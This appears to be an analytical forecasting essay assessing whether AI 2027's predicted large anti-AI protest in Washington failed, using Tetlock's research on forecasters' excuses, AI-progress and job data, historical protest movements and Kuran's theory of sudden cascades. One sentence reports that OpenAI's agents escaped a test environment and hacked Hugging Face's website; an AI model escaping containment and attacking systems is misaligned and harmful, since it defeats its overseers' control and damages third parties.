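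For some questions, Tetlock also checked whether the experts changed their minds when they were wrong. Beforehand, he asked each expert how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely each outcome was if that view was right and if the main rival view was right. Bayes' rule uses those answers to calculate how much the expert's confidence should change after each outcome. After the deadline, he asked the experts again how confident they were.

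Experts whose predictions came true raised their confidence by roughly the right amount, but those whose predictions failed didn't lower it enough. Tetlock called people who explain most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". After a failure, foxes made about 59% of the change that their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs made 19%. Suppose someone's confidence in a theory should fall from 50% to 10% because the protest it predicted didn't happen. A typical fox would lower it to about 26%, and a typical hedgehog to 42%.

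The experts gave reasons for changing their minds so little. Tetlock listed seven kinds, including that the expert was only wrong about the timing, that the conditions for the prediction had never arisen, and that it had almost come true. Experts whose forecasts had failed found these arguments much more convincing than did those whose forecasts had succeeded. For example, some experts who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly worked.

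The arguments could still be true, since better plotters might have won in 1991. But experts used such arguments selectively, which is evidence of bias. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", Tetlock found that experts readily accepted that history had nearly gone differently when this rescued a failed forecast, but resisted such claims when they threatened their favourite explanation of the past. So a useful check on any defence is whether the forecaster would accept it from a rival.

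### Is the protest late because AI is?

A forecaster can always move a deadline, so "not yet" should count as a fair defence only if the cause of the delay can be measured independently of the missing event. The new deadline should also follow from the length of the delay.

The AI Futures Project published a suitable measurement in February 2026, when it reviewed its predictions for 2025. It estimated how fast 15 numerical predictions were coming true, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the story the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. The best score on a programming test was also behind, at 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's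 revenue was slightly ahead.

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To stop these from dominating the result, the authors averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is defensible, because the authors were less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than how much there would be. But the result is fragile. The published curve for one measure, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, contained an error. Progress on that measure was 66% against the published curve and 104% against the curve their model implied.

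AI 2027 came out at the start of April 2025, 18 to 21 months before the protest it forecast for the last quarter of 2026. At 65% of the forecast pace, those intervals become about 28 and 32 months, which moves the protest to roughly August to December 2027. Other estimates of the pace, such as the preliminary 75% that the AI Futures Project added in July 2026, give different dates.

| Estimate of AI's pace | Pace | When the protest would be due |
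|---|---|---|
| The story's own schedule | 100% | October to December 2026 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | January to April 2027 |
| Preliminary update, July 2026 | 75% | April to July 2027 |
| Main estimate, February 2026 | 65% | August to December 2027 |
| Lowest estimate, February 2026 | 58% | November 2027 to April 2028 |

The four later windows cover 16 months in total, so a defender who waited to see when a protest happened could probably find a pace that matched. A looser tolerance would make this problem worse. The AI Futures Project wrote that the developments it described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. It didn't extend this to 2026, but if the protest had the same leeway, it could happen as late as the end of 2033 without counting as a miss.

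Stretching the dates also assumes that the public reacts at a speed set by AI progress. The 65% figure can't support that assumption because it includes no measure of public behaviour. The closest the review came to grading a social claim was confirming that AI agents had struggled to get widespread use. Yet a month earlier, Lifland had treated public opinion as something that can be forecast, inviting readers of the AI Futures Project blog to predict it for 2026. In polls, general concern about AI was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, which suggests that public opinion hasn't followed the technology. If slower AI progress wouldn't have changed public concern much, it can hardly explain why a predicted protest is late.

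### The forecasts of November 2026

In February the forecasters calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. A defender of the protest forecast could then reasonably have said that the whole scenario was running about a year late.

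The forecasts soon moved the other way. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates again.

The big change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put this measure five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. Less than three months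 earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

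This makes it much harder to argue that the protest is late because AI progress is behind the forecast. If the protest depended on the measure that is five months ahead of the forecast, it should have taken place between May and July 2026. No AI protest in Washington is known to have come close to that size in those months.

A defender could question the new estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the five-month lead could disappear. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), which follows Tadepalli's earlier explainer of METR's report, argues that some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments. It also argues that faster AI research doesn't show that superintelligence is near, but this doesn't help defend the forecast of a protest, because people in AI 2027 march a year before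 superintelligence exists.

The best remaining timing defence is that people react to the AI they meet at work, not to what happens inside Anthropic. That is plausible, and the lag between the two could be long. But AI 2027 has no such lag, because the cheap new model, the fear for jobs and the protest all appear in the same three months. Anyone who adds a lag now should say how long it is and measure it by what is happening to jobs.

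### Had AI taken enough jobs?

Forecasters can fairly say that a precondition wasn't met if that is true and their original prediction depended on it. The prediction then remains untested. In the late 2026 chapter of AI 2027, AI has already taken some jobs, and many people fear that the next AIs will take theirs. These two conditions could lead people to march about jobs.

Polls in 2026 clearly showed fear about jobs, although far more people expected job losses in general than worried about their own job.

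In AI 2027, job losses are fairly small, AI has also created jobs, and only junior software engineers face a job market in turmoil. The evidence from 2026 is similar. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analyst counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Only about 1,200 of the layoffs came in October. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the same total with 319,000 new jobs building data centres.

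The damage to young workers also resembles the story. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026 those rates add up to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. Young software developers were among the groups with substantial losses. For workers of all ages the difference was modest, and employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by 1.1% a year.

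Older workers seem to suffer in another way. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest. Both findings can be true, because an employer who stops hiring graduates hurts young people without laying anyone off.

It is less certain that AI caused these losses. A research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, found the evidence inconclusive. One study it covers found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, when interest rates were rising. According to the review, chief executives would also rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists similar disagreements. In one Danish study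 on its list, the changes at each firm were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI.

Whether people protest, though, depends less on the true cause of layoffs than on what they believe caused them. A programmer whose employer blames AI for their dismissal has a reason to march against AI, even if the real cause was interest rates. If companies exaggerate AI's role, protests probably become more likely.

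So both preconditions were present, at about the strength AI 2027 describes, and the precondition defence fails. A defender might reply that it takes mass layoffs to make people protest, and those haven't happened. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for one more year.

Goldman's claim that the layoffs are only delayed is a fairly good "not yet" defence. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's reasoning that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for economic downturns. Others can check this explanation against past recessions, and a future recession could show it to be wrong. If companies that use AI heavily then cut no more jobs than other companies, Goldman would need another explanation, such as the sceptics' view that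 bosses keep staff for reasons that have little to do with how much they produce.

Someone could base a new protest forecast on Goldman's forecast, for example that 10,000 people will march in Washington within a year of a recession that eliminates millions of office jobs. That would be reasonable, but it would be closer to Citrini Research's scenario than to AI 2027, in which people march before job losses affect them.

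### Near misses and substitutes

A forecaster can fairly claim that an event nearly happened only if they can identify something small that prevented it. In Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, for example, the separatists lost by about one percentage point, so someone who had predicted a separatist win could reasonably say they were almost right. That forecaster should also accept that they would have been almost wrong if the separatists had narrowly won.

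The Washington protest is nowhere near this close, since no AI protest there is known to have drawn more than a few hundred people. A near miss would be something like a march of 8,000, or one that the authorities banned after unions had booked coaches for 10,000 people. Sign-ups alone wouldn't be enough, because few people who join a campaign online go on to march.

The claim that an event happened in another form is a fair defence if the forecaster's reasoning leads to the substitute as well as to the original event. A strike by programmers over AI would pass this test, because fear for jobs could cause either a strike or a march. This defence is more tempting because the public did turn against AI in 2026, including through ballot measures on data centres. But most opponents of data centres have worries other than jobs, so their victories support the broad claim that AI would become unpopular,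 not the claim that frightened workers would march.

Substitutes also make success too easy if the forecaster can choose them afterwards. Suppose someone might accept any of ten events in place of the protest, and each has a 20% chance of happening even if the forecaster's theory is wrong. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Naming a single substitute in advance would keep the chance at 20%.

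### How to grade the protest prediction

Graders could still fix their rules before 31 December 2026. These would suit the prediction in AI 2027.

1. Write down what counts. The event is one gathering in Washington DC, on one day, of at least 10,000 people whose main demand is against AI or its effects. Protests in several cities don't add up.
2. Set separate dates for the event and the evidence. The protest has to happen by 31 December 2026, but graders should accept reports until 31 January 2027, so that the answer doesn't depend on how quickly someone updates a database.
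3. Decide how to handle conflicting counts. If the lowest credible estimate is at least 10,000, the prediction succeeds. If the highest is below 10,000, it fails. Otherwise the result is "disputed". An organiser's figure shouldn't settle the matter without photographs or an independent count.
4. Name the preconditions and where to look them up. Pew's question about jobs and Stanford's figures for young workers are good choices. Both conditions held in 2026, so graders can't call the prediction untested.
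5. Define a near miss. Estimates of one crowd can easily differ by a third, so 7,000 to 9,999 people is a sensible range. Graders should report a near miss but still score it as a failure.
6. Allow one extension, and score it separately. The latest published figure for AI's pace, 75%, gives a new deadline of 31 July 2027. A protest by then would be a late success, and the original prediction would remain a failure.
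7. List any substitutes now. A protest of 10,000 people about AI and jobs in another American city would be a fair one, with partial credit. Ballot measures and opposition to data centres belong to a different prediction.
8. Use several probabilities, since AI 2027 gives none. If there is no protest, the Brier score is 0.04 for a forecast of 20%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.81 for 90%. A probability that the authors supplied now would reflect what they know in December 2026, not what they believed when they wrote the story.
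9. Give the grading to someone who has no stake in the result, and publish the authors' reply beside the grade.

Tetlock tried giving his experts partial credit when they claimed to have been almost right or only early, and this narrowed the gap in scores between hedgehogs and foxes. He also reported the unadjusted scores, so readers could see how much difference the partial credit made. Graders of AI 2027 should likewise publish scores with and without it.

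## How quickly have earlier movements grown from small to mass protests?

Protests have grown fastest after disasters. At least 60,000 people marched in Washington within six weeks of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, and perhaps 15,000 marched in Tokyo a month after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Movements without a disaster took five months to about two years to draw 10,000 people to one place, and some alarming issues never drew that many. AI had its own shock in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation made the risk of extinction from AI headline news, but no protest in the following ten weeks is known to have drawn more than about 1,000 people.

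### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The health effects were not serious, but more than 100,000 people fled their homes, according to Missouri Western's *Walter Cronkite* (2016). On 6 May, 39 days after the meltdown, a crowd marched from the White House to the Capitol to oppose nuclear power.

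*Biggest no-nuke rally rocks Washington* (Weiss, 1979) reported that police put that crowd at 65,000 to 75,000 and the organisers put it at 125,000. A student reporter gave a range of 70,000 to 150,000 in The Michigan Daily's *Carter backs nukes for now* (1979). In Media Burn's *Nuclear Power*, a television programme filmed at the rally, the presenter estimated 60,000 to 70,000. The lower figures are more credible because the police and the presenter had less reason to exaggerate. Even 60,000 is six times the threshold for a large protest.

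The turnout surprised the organisers. Donald Ross, the coordinator, told The Michigan Daily that they had put the event together in less than three weeks and expected about 25,000 people. In *The May 6 demonstration*, an appraisal in a communist newspaper, Marcy (1979) recalled higher expectations of about 35,000, or 50,000 at most, and wrote that the true scale became clear only a week beforehand.

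Three weeks was enough because an antinuclear movement already existed. More than 200 groups joined the organisers' coalition, and over 624 buses brought participants from 26 states, or about 28,000 people at 45 to a bus. One of the best-known antinuclear groups, the Clamshell Alliance, had been fighting a planned power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, since 1976. Police arrested 1,414 people at an occupation of the site in 1977, and a legal rally there in 1978 drew between 12,000 and 20,000 people.

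New groups also formed in response to the accident. Gallone (1979), in *Local No Nuke group attends weekend rally*, reported that about 175 people went to Washington with one from Pennsylvania, which was an offshoot of an existing environmental group and had no official name yet.

Where campaigners were already active, large crowds came even sooner. About 25,000 people marched in San Francisco within two weeks of the accident, in a region where activists were trying to stop the Diablo Canyon power station. In West Germany, farmers opposed to a nuclear waste site at Gorleben had set off for Hanover before the accident. When they arrived, three days after the accident, about 100,000 people joined them.

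The American movement peaked that September, when more than 200,000 people attended a rally in New York. On the second anniversary of the accident, about 7,000 people came to a march in Harrisburg sponsored by 11 labour unions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear protesters mark Pennsylvania mishap*. Harrisburg is much smaller than New York, so the fall in turnout exaggerates the movement's decline, but organisers clearly had limited time to make use of public alarm.

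In Japan, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011. On 10 April, a loose network based around second-hand shops in Tokyo held a march that it said drew 15,000 people. A rally in September drew 60,000 by the organisers' count, though police figures were half that or lower.

The biggest Japanese protests came more than a year after the accident. In March 2012 about 300 activists began to gather outside the prime minister's office on Friday evenings. In June the government decided to restart two reactors at Ōi, and by the end of that month organisers claimed a crowd of at least 150,000, while police estimated around 20,000. Even by the police figure, the Friday protest had grown more than sixtyfold in three months. On 16 July organisers counted 170,000 people at a rally in Yoyogi Park and police counted 75,000. The Friday protest began at about the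 size of London's AI march of February 2026, but Japan had recently lived through a nuclear disaster, and the protest's growth followed a government decision that people could demand to reverse.

### The nuclear freeze and the school strikes

The campaign for a nuclear freeze grew more slowly. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between 500,000 and a million people protested in Central Park and the surrounding streets in New York.

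Relations between the superpowers had worsened since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and members of the Reagan administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, but no single accident set off the protest. Organisers used the 26 months to recruit churches, professional associations and town meetings. In November 1980 voters in parts of western Massachusetts backed a freeze in a referendum, and many other places followed. These local votes helped build a mass protest instead of replacing it, which gives some reason to think that the 2026 ballot victories against data centres could also lead to marches.

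The school climate strikes grew faster from a smaller start. Greta Thunberg, then 15, began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018. Pupils elsewhere copied her, and 150 days later, on 17 January 2019, police counted 12,500 of them in Brussels. By 15 March, organisers claimed more than a million strikers worldwide. On 20 September, New York City estimated the crowd there at 60,000, while organisers said 250,000.

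Thunberg's protest was easy to copy. A pupil needed no permit or money, missed only a day of school, and had hundreds of potential recruits in the same building. The strikers also joined a cause that was decades old. Hundreds of thousands of people had attended a climate march in New York in 2014, and at least 65,000 had marched in Brussels six weeks before the pupils did. Because the strikes were a new tactic within an established movement, they are a poor guide to how fast a new movement can grow.

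### Alarm that didn't fill the streets

People remember the movements that succeeded, so a fair comparison has to include issues that caused alarm but few protests.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, which revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A coalition of more than 100 organisations held a rally in Washington on 26 October, 143 days after the first report. Its petition had more than half a million signatures, but estimates of the crowd ranged from only hundreds to a few thousand. Divided opinion may explain some of the gap between signatures and turnout, as Americans were about evenly split over the programme. Few could point to any harm it had done them. In Berlin, where privacy groups had marched nearly every year since 2006, organisers claimed a turnout of about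 20,000 that September.

Genetically modified food went on sale in the United States in 1994. In some polls about nine in ten Americans wanted labels on it, but large protests never followed. The closest was the March Against Monsanto on 25 May 2013, which organisers claimed drew two million people in 436 cities around the world. That figure may be far too high, and it still averages fewer than 5,000 people per city. People who disliked the food could buy organic or vote for labels. Californians rejected mandatory labels in a 2012 referendum, but Congress required them in 2016.

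Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, is the closest parallel to AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the magazine *Wired* that self-replicating machines, genetic engineering and robotics could wipe out humanity. Like the researcher who resigned in 2026, he was an insider describing a future catastrophe. His essay was famous among people who followed technology, but years later most Americans told pollsters they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. One of the biggest protests against nanotechnology, at the opening of a research centre in Grenoble, France, in 2006, drew about 1,000 people.

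In the table, the wait runs from the start of each case to the first known gathering of 10,000 in one place.

| Case | Start | First known large protest | Wait | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 28 Mar 1979 | San Francisco, Apr 1979 | Under 2 weeks | About 25,000 |
| Three Mile Island, national march | 28 Mar 1979 | Washington, 6 May 1979 | 39 days | 60,000–150,000 |
| Fukushima | 11 Mar 2011 | Tokyo, 10 Apr 2011 | 30 days | 15,000 (organisers) |
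| School climate strikes | 20 Aug 2018 | Brussels, 17 Jan 2019 | 150 days | 12,500 (police) |
| Nuclear freeze | Apr 1980 | New York, 12 June 1982 | 26 months at most | 500,000–1 million |
| Surveillance, United States | 5 June 2013 | None | – | At most a few thousand |
| Modified food, United States | 1994 | None known | – | – |
| Nanotechnology | Apr 2000 | None known | – | About 1,000 |
| AI, after the resignation | 8 Sept 2026 | None by 6 Dec 2026 | – | At most about 1,000 |

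These cases were chosen for convenience, so the share that succeeded isn't a base rate. Nobody keeps a list of alarms that didn't lead to mass protest, and a complete one would probably be far longer than the list of mass movements. The waiting times are more informative. When a large protest followed a disaster, it came within weeks, while the two movements that grew without a disaster took months or years.

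### Suddenly imposed grievances

Resource mobilisation, the leading theory of protest in the 1970s, held that discontent is nearly always present and so can't explain why people protest at one time and not another. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that the timing depends on changes in the supply of resources such as money, free time and organisation.

Edward Walsh, a sociologist at Penn State, studied the towns around Three Mile Island and disagreed. Many of the people who joined protest groups there had shown little interest in nuclear power before the accident. Their resources were much the same in April 1979 as in March, but they had a new and serious complaint, which Walsh called a "suddenly imposed grievance". Such a grievance begins on a particular day and affects people who did nothing to cause it and have someone to blame. Walsh concluded that researchers should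 treat grievances as a variable.

Protests for gun control followed the same pattern. On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Thirty-eight days later, between 200,000 and 800,000 people marched in Washington for stricter gun laws.

A sudden grievance can also make up for a lack of contacts. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists in four organisations that formed around Three Mile Island. In two communities, people were less likely to join through friends and existing networks, and came together over a shared grievance. In the two larger communities, many activists had protested before. AI protests have so far relied more on personal contacts, as at the San Francisco march in March 2026.

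Walsh didn't claim that resources are irrelevant. In *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster*, Neal (1983) agreed that grievances vary, and found that how much money a group needs depends on its type. The study drew on more than 140 interviews and covered 17 local groups formed around hazards such as floods and toxic waste. Most operated on very little money, and only four had directly received a grant. They relied on members with time to spare, often housewives and retired people, and on favours such as free photocopying. Regional organisations depended on large sums to pay for staff and offices.

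Local fights over data centres fit Walsh's description well, because a developer's announcement gives residents a sudden grievance and someone to blame. The risk of extinction fits it less well. Extinction would be far worse than noise from a data centre, but the danger isn't tied to a particular place or date, and it threatens everyone equally.

### Why uprisings surprise people

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why revolutions that seem inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone when they happen. He gives the example of Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired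 the following April.

Kuran's explanation is that people under a repressive government hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs two things. One is reputation, since openly joining the opposition is more rewarding, and less dangerous, when many others have joined. The other is integrity, because pretending to support a government one hates is unpleasant. A person sides openly with the opposition if

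*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *x* is how strongly the person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the share of society they expect to support it openly. *F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, *f* is the social reward for siding with the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people who privately favour the opposition less strongly begin to support it openly.

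If each function equals the number in its brackets, the condition reduces to *x* > 1 − *S*. For example, 10% of a country's people might openly oppose the government while everyone else has a private *x* of 0.85. As long as people expect the opposition's share to stay at 10%, nobody else joins, because joining requires an *x* above 0.90. If a minor event then raises the expected share to 16%, the threshold falls to 0.84 and everyone joins the opposition. In a second country where everyone else's *x* is 0.5, the same event would change nothing, even though an observer could not have told the two countries apart beforehand.

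Kuran's model closely resembles Granovetter's threshold model, but it also explains why nobody can see the thresholds and why people later forget that they couldn't. After a revolution, former supporters of the old government exaggerate how early they turned against it. Historians also give more attention to evidence that fits the outcome. Some explain the Russian Revolution of 1917 by the strikes that preceded it, although strikes were much rarer in the decade before the revolution than in the previous decade. Historians also look for causes as big as the event and overlook small ones, such as a regiment of inexperienced soldiers.

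### What this means for forecasts

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies his theory to the fall of communism in eastern Europe, predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. If Kuran is right, a forecaster should spread the probability of a mass protest over many years instead of concentrating it on one date. A steady trend in turnout would be a poor guide, because most of the growth may come in a single jump. A convincing explanation of why a movement suddenly grew would also be weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen it.

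Not everyone accepts this pessimism. The *American Journal of Sociology* published Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) alongside a reply of sorts from Randall Collins, who thought sociologists could predict such things. In the 1980s Collins had predicted the decline of the Soviet empire from its overstretched borders. His forecast covered a span of decades, so the two views are easier to reconcile than they look. A forecaster may be able to say that a society is under strain without knowing which year people will revolt.

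Sudden jumps in protest size are possible under Kuran's theory, but that doesn't make them common. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) used computer simulations to test whether the model can explain why such cascades happen at all and yet are rare. The theory can also be used to predict an uprising at any quiet time. Opponents of genetically modified food could have used it for 30 years to argue that a vast crowd was about to appear. The theory is therefore a reason to keep a modest probability on a sudden mass protest, but not to raise that probability very far.

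The idea also fits some groups better than others. *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) extends it from revolutions to large social movements, including those in democracies. But Americans aren't hiding their worry about AI. Most of them tell pollsters about it, and they don't risk arrest by doing so. The polls don't measure whether they would act on that worry. Kuran hoped that better surveys would one day measure a society's potential for revolution, though he noted that publishing the results might set off the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it. No one seems to have tried the equivalent for AI, which would be to ask worried people how many others would have to march before they joined.

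### The resignation of 8 September 2026

Preference falsification describes AI companies better than it describes the public. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language in the press.

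Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected responses from people in the industry. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, gave this admission as much prominence as the resignation. Another Anthropic employee called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and a third employee said they would gladly give up their company shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

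This looks like a small version of Kuran's cascade, in which one person spoke and others found it easier to follow. But some AI researchers had published similar fears for years, so what was new was partly that they all spoke at once and the public was listening. None of them faced the risks that Iranians did in 1978. They were also stating a belief, which takes a minute to post, rather than showing they were willing to march.

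Coxon's post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo copied it, and Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reports over 150 million, apparently for the post that opened the thread. These figures count how often X displayed a post, so the number of people who saw it was smaller. The story also reached people who don't use X. Coxon appeared on CNN the next day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

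Forlini suggested several reasons why this warning spread further than earlier ones. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Many people were also already worried about data centres and jobs. But Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law, which left frightened readers with nothing to do.

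Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, and the group protested outside Downing Street a week after the resignation. Joseph Miller, its director, said the campaign had grown steadily for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Huck interviewed one of the organisers of an emergency protest, Laiba Rehman, a student who had already put an astrophysics degree on hold because she thought AI might cause extinction within two years. On the day of the Downing Street protest, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings".

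### How the ten weeks compare with Three Mile Island

At least 60,000 people marched in Washington 39 days after the Three Mile Island accident. By 17 October, 39 days after Coxon's resignation, no AI protest held since the resignation was known to have drawn more than a few dozen people. The largest protest in response came 74 days after the resignation, when PauseAI UK drew about 1,000 people by the higher estimates. Relative to population, the Washington march was around 18 times as big.

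The two shocks may have multiplied each movement's turnout by roughly similar amounts, from very different starting points. The biggest American antinuclear rally before the accident had drawn 12,000 to 20,000 people, and the Washington march was three to six times as large. London's AI march in February 2026 drew about 300, and November's was up to about three times as large. This is only one pair of cases, and both movements might have grown anyway, but the comparison suggests that much of the difference in crowd size existed before either shock.

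The clearest difference is that antinuclear campaigners already had more than 200 groups. Within six weeks of the accident they had filled hundreds of buses, and Joni Mitchell and Jackson Browne sang at the Capitol. The AI groups had tens of thousands of new names on a list but few people with time to telephone them. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a survey of such groups from late November, calls them very underfunded and warns that money takes time to arrive and to have an effect. Gates used to run one of these groups and so has some sympathy with their requests, but the point agrees with Neal's finding that regional organisations need money even if neighbourhood ones don't, and a national march needs regional organisations.

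Protests can also grow quickly when a physical event disrupts people's lives, as they did after the Fukushima accident. Japan's antinuclear movement was weak in early 2011, yet within a month of the accident a network of shopkeepers could apparently bring out thousands of people. The accident had forced tens of thousands from their homes, and people in Tokyo worried about their tap water. In September 2026 nobody had to evacuate, and most people experienced the hacking by AI agents only as news.

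Protests can grow quickly even when people can't see the danger itself. Radiation is as hard to perceive as a misbehaving AI model, and the comedian Dick Gregory told the crowd in Washington that their task was to "give radiation an odor". The evacuation had already made the risk much easier to understand, because television viewers could see packed cars and empty schools.

Three Mile Island also gave people a place to associate with the danger. The United States had around 70 working reactors, and anyone who lived near one could imagine the same accident there. Campaigners could demand that the government close a particular plant, which officials had the power to do. People can march to AI companies' offices, but closing one office wouldn't stop a model that runs in data centres around the world. A pause is a clear demand, but several companies and probably two rival governments would have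 to agree to it.

Few people came to the 2013 surveillance rally even though more than 100 groups backed it, which suggests that organisation alone is not enough. Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026 had a similar problem, though holding it on a weekday may also have reduced turnout. The protests after Fukushima suggest that a strong enough physical shock can make up for weak organisations. The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that strong organisations can build a mass protest without such a shock if they have two years. In September 2026, the movement against AI risk had an alarming piece of news, but neither a physical shock nor strong organisations.

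That makes the autumn a test of Jedlička's (2026) prediction, in *Why do we need social singularity*, that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause sudden social conflict before the technology arrives. The paper criticises scenarios in which people passively let AI take over, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, as an early example of organised resistance to technology. But the Luddites were reacting to machines that were already cutting their wages. In September 2026 expectation alone changed what people read, what researchers would say in public and how many people joined a mailing list, though it had much less effect on how many protested.

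## How likely is a protest of 10,000 or 100,000 people in the next few years?

There is roughly a 35% chance that 10,000 people will gather in one place to protest about AI risk before 2030, and roughly a 60% chance if protests over any complaint about AI are counted. For a crowd of 100,000, the chances are about 10% and 25%. These figures are judgements based on four methods that give very different answers.

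### If London's marches keep growing

About 300 people marched in London on 28 February 2026. On 21 November, 266 days later, about 1,000 did, according to Mills. The crowd therefore doubled 1.74 times (log₂(1,000 / 300)), or once every 153 days. Growing tenfold takes 3.32 doublings, or 509 days. If the marches kept growing at that rate, they would reach 10,000 people in April 2028 and 100,000 in September 2029.

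Both counts are uncertain, and small changes to them move the dates by years.

| February crowd | November crowd | Doubling time | Reaches 10,000 | Reaches 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 4 months | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 5 months | Apr 2028 | Sept 2029 |
| 300 | 500 | 12 months | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |
| 500 | 500 | No growth | Never | Never |

Before the November march, PauseAI UK estimated in *One year of PauseAI UK* that its protests were doubling in size about every seven months. At that rate, about 710 people would have marched on 21 November, which is between the low and high estimates of turnout. In the comments, Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race calculated that the same rate would produce a protest of about 10,000 people by February 2029. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, replied that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number,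 and that he meant only that the protests were growing and the growth was accelerating.

Two points can't show that growth is exponential. A straight line fits them equally well, adding about 700 people every nine months and reaching 10,000 in 2036. Much of the growth may also have come in a single jump after the alarming news of September 2026, in which case there is no steady rate to extend.

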